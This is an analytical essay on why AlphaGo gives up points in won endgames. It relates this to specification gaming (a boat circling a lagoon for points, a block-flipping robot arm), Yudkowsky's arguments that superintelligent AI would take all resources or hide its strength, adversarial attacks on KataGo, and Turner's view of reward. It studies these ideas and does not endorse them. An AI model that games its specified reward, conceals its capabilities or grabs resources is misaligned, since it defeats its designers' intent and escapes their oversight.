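Morandin and colleagues trace AlphaGo's suboptimal endgame moves to the win-lose reward, and their complaint is practical. A student who reviews a game with a program wants to see the best way to finish it, but a program that is winning anyway may show a move that loses two points. The researchers also want to rank players by the handicap at which each wins half their games, and to let students improve by playing with a gradually shrinking handicap. Pasqualini and colleagues also want to find the perfect game, in which each player secures the best score that the other can't prevent.

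However, a win-lose reward can serve these purposes if komi varies. Suppose that Black can force a win with a komi of 8.5 but not with 9.5. Black can then guarantee a lead of 9 points on the board but not 10, so perfect play gives Black exactly 9. With a komi of 8.5, a Black player who only wants to win still needs all 9 points.

SAI's networks learned something like this on the 7×7 board. They estimated the fair komi at about 9 points, in line with strong professionals' tentative solutions, although each training game recorded only who won. This suggests that AlphaGo's fixed komi of 7.5 was a bigger obstacle than its reward was. But a program playing at the ordinary komi will still give up points once it is safely ahead, so a teacher would have to adjust the komi for each position or change what the search maximises, as SAI does.

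The highest-scoring move isn't always the one a student should copy. A student who leads by ten points and starts a fight to gain two more may lose it, even if the program would have won.

### The reward is incomplete

A reward of +1 for every win values all wins equally, regardless of margin. In AlphaGo Zero, the policy network's prior, errors in the value estimates and any remaining exploration noise together determine which win the program pursues. Nobody chose these factors for that purpose. If its developers or users prefer a win by ten points to a win by half a point, the reward leaves out part of what they want.

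The program could use the margin only as a tie-breaker, playing for points when two moves win equally often. This would not lose it any games, but it would rarely apply, because a search seldom gives two moves exactly the same estimate. For the margin to matter more often, the program would have to treat near-ties as ties. If it ignored any difference below 0.1 percentage points, in the worst case it would give up about 0.1 percentage points of winning probability on each move, or 10 percentage points over a hundred of its own moves.

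Someone also has to choose the tie-breaker between moves that are equally likely to win. A spectator might prefer a larger margin, while a tournament organiser might prefer a quick finish. If nobody cares how the program wins, the win-lose reward isn't missing anything.

### Comparison with specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples, including one in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one.

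Another well-known case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned from the game's score, which rises when the boat hits targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

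| Task | Reward | What the designers wanted | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Points for hitting targets | Finish the race quickly | Circled in a lagoon |
| Stacking blocks | Height of the red block's bottom face | Red block on top of the blue one | Flipped the red block over |
| Go | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Win the game | Won, sometimes by half a point |

AlphaGo won its games, whereas the boat never finished and the arm never stacked the blocks. AlphaGo's slack moves fit the definition only if its designers also intended it to win by a large margin, but Hassabis, like Silver and colleagues, described the goal simply as winning.

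Krakovna and colleagues use AlphaGo as an example of a correct specification. They cite move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised experts and proved pivotal, as the kind of creative solution that a good specification allows. They add that good and bad surprises lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. In *Reward Hacking*, a lecture for a university course on AI, Hasegawa-Johnson similarly presents a slack move, move 167 of the same game, as a strategy that AlphaGo's teachers didn't know. He then turns to examples of agents defeating their designers' goals.

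For a teacher who wants the best endgame, the same reward could count as a poor specification. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers can easily miss one of their own criteria and make a specification too broad. Even then, slack play differs from the boat race, where the boat earned more reward by circling than it could have by finishing. A better optimiser would have circled more efficiently. A Go program earns nothing extra by giving up points needlessly, and if it could estimate its chance of winning more accurately, it would keep any points that made the win even slightly safer.

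A closer parallel to the boat race would be a Go program that neglects winning because it is collecting points. SAI came close to this, losing many more games when its search played for every point.

Krakovna and colleagues classify the boat's targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are potential-based, meaning they reward changes in some measure of the agent's position. Suppose a Go program gained 0.01 for each point its lead grew and lost 0.01 for each point it shrank. If its lead started at zero, these rewards would total 0.01 times its final lead, so a win by 20.5 points would add 0.2 more than a win by 0.5.

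The designers would have to subtract this bonus at the end to guarantee that the best strategy stays the same, and every win would then earn the same reward again. They could use points to guide learning without changing the goal, but rewarding a larger final margin would change it.

### Yudkowsky on the Lee Sedol match

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI could destroy humanity, saw AlphaGo's play as a small example of how powerful optimisers behave. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) was written after the second game against Lee and posted during the third. He suspected that AlphaGo far outclassed Lee. The board could look balanced to professionals while Lee's chances steadily shrank, because AlphaGo played to improve its chance of winning and not to gain points.

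Building a lead wasn't part of AlphaGo's objective, and the best way to win turned out not to require one. People expected a strong player to build a visible lead because that is how people try to win. Yudkowsky called this an unforeseen maximum. He also called it edge instantiation, the idea that the best solution to a problem often lies at an extreme of what is possible and lacks features people consider typical.

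Later experiments fit the first idea better than the second. If the best result were at an extreme, any move towards a more typical solution would make the result worse. But against the weak opponent W3, changing SAI's objective more than doubled its average winning margin and hardly changed its winning rate. When a program is far enough ahead, playing for a narrow win and playing for a large one give it almost the same chance of winning.

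A board may look even because AlphaGo had an advantage that professionals couldn't see, as Yudkowsky suspected, or because it had a visible lead and gave part of it away. In the first case, AlphaGo could have played without making any slack moves.

Yudkowsky also argued that people can't spot such a player's mistakes. If someone thinks X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, we should conclude that the person misjudged how likely one of the moves was to win. He suggested predicting its moves by imagining a time machine that returns whichever move will lead to a win.

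This advice is about winning, not points. In the earlier endgame with two isolated border plays, White gives up four points by taking the smaller one first. An observer can see this by counting, and would be wrong only to say that it endangers the win. The time machine couldn't predict which play White would take first, because both moves win.

Strong Go programs also make mistakes that lose games. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) reports that in 2022 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a stronger program than AlphaGo.

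After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky wrote that the loss at least partly invalidated his account, and that playing apparently even games might be a quirk of Monte Carlo search rather than a sign of very efficient play. He expected stronger programs to settle the question within a few years, and they have partly done so. KataGo gives some weight to points and is still superhuman, so superhuman play doesn't have to produce narrow wins. SAI used Monte Carlo search for both its narrow and its large wins, which suggests that the margin depends heavily on what the search maximises.

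He also compared AlphaGo with an AI that hides its strength until it is sure of victory, but didn't think AlphaGo was doing this. AlphaGo probably had no model of human beings and played as if its opponent were another AlphaGo. Its narrow wins are therefore not evidence that a program would deceive people, though they show that observers can misjudge who is ahead.

### Does an agent that is sure to win leave resources unused?

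Eight years later, Yudkowsky (2024) used a chess program to make almost the opposite point. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that a superintelligent AI with no concern for people wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight, even though Earth receives less than a billionth of what the Sun gives off. One step in the argument is that systems good at solving hard problems tend to use everything they can get. His example is the chess program Stockfish 16, which fights for every pawn. He writes that someone could build a version that lets its opponent have a pawn or two once it is sure to win, but that it wouldn't be simpler to build.

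Some readers replied that simple game-playing programs already behave this way. One reader cited HexHex, which learned the connection game Hex by maximising its estimated chance of winning, and an early version of the attack on KataGo, in which KataGo passed when it should have played on. Another recalled Redmond's video reviews of games that AlphaGo played against itself. The winner might lead by 1.5 or 2.5 points with 20 moves left and finish only half a point ahead. The moves that shrank the lead didn't make the win safer, but AlphaGo never lost a game because of them.

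The KataGo example is weaker than it looks because KataGo lost games by passing, so it wasn't choosing between equally good ways to win. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that the attack stops working once KataGo uses even a small amount of search, which suggests that KataGo misjudged the positions. Lc0 is a better example because it plays the same game as Stockfish and, in Brausch's experience, gave up pieces for nothing in winning endgames.

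AlphaGo and Lc0 are good evidence against the claim that a program searching for winning outcomes will try to take every resource by default. They also show that a program doesn't need a special mechanism to stop it from pursuing extra gains, since a reward that saturates can be enough.

But these programs don't refute the larger argument about sunlight. AlphaGo's reward has a ceiling, since nothing is worth more than a certain win. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligent AI to have at least some goals without such a ceiling, so it could always do a little better with more energy. The nearest equivalent in Go is an agent that maximises its margin, because each extra point would raise its reward.

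A ceiling on the reward doesn't guarantee restraint either. On the logistic curve, an agent with perfect estimates would still keep its spare points, so a more capable agent might take far more than it needed as insurance.

AlphaGo also doesn't leave points to benefit its opponent. It is indifferent to who gets them, so even a slight reason would lead it to take them. Yudkowsky makes the related point that an agent aiming only for a good enough result might build another agent that takes everything, because that result would be good enough too.

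### Does the trained program seek its reward?

Both sides of that exchange assume that a program wants what its reward measures. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, questions this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. He argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents.

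Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes. Turner sees no reason for it to then want to press the button, because its training never strengthened decisions aimed at the button.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that an agent that understands the world well will usually earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour agents that aim at reward. Turner anticipates such arguments in his essay by pointing to evolution, which selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about it. Richard Ngo agreed with part of Turner's view but thought he had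 stated it far too strongly. Ngo suggested distinguishing what the training algorithm optimises from what the trained policy optimises.

Evidence from Go can't settle this dispute, because winning and being rewarded always coincided in AlphaGo's training. They would no longer coincide if someone changed the match software after training to record a win for whichever player passed first. AlphaGo Zero would still play normal Go, because its network learned from the old results and its search still scores finished games by the old rules. If its training resumed with the new results, it would probably learn to pass immediately.

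This fits Turner's description of reward as something that changes the network. But AlphaGo Zero has no information beyond the board, so we can't infer from it what an agent would do if it understood its own training and could interfere with it.

Turner's essay is about policy-gradient methods, such as the one that trained AlphaGo's second policy network in 2016. He has since argued that its lesson also applies to AlphaZero, whose search relies on a learned value network and could end up pursuing something that was only correlated with reward in the past. A critic replied that a longer search gets more of its values from finished games, which are scored by the real win-lose rule, and so corrects the network's errors. On this view, the network only reduces the amount of computation the search needs.

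Territory went along with winning throughout AlphaGo Zero's training, so the program could have come to pursue territory for its own sake. If it had, it should keep collecting points in games it has already won. Programs of this kind often play slack moves instead, giving up points that no longer matter, which is some evidence that they track winning fairly closely. They don't track it perfectly, since they also play many endgame moves they no longer need. KataGo's losses to the attacking programs show how far a learned estimate can depart from the real result.

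*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) again describes reward functions as tools for controlling how training updates a network. Turner also denies that a reward is best understood as a statement of how good an outcome is. On this view, equal rewards for a win by half a point and a win by fifty would mean that training treats the two results alike, not that the program values them equally. The argument that margins can't influence what AlphaGo Zero learns holds whether or not Turner is right, because it depends only on the data used in training.
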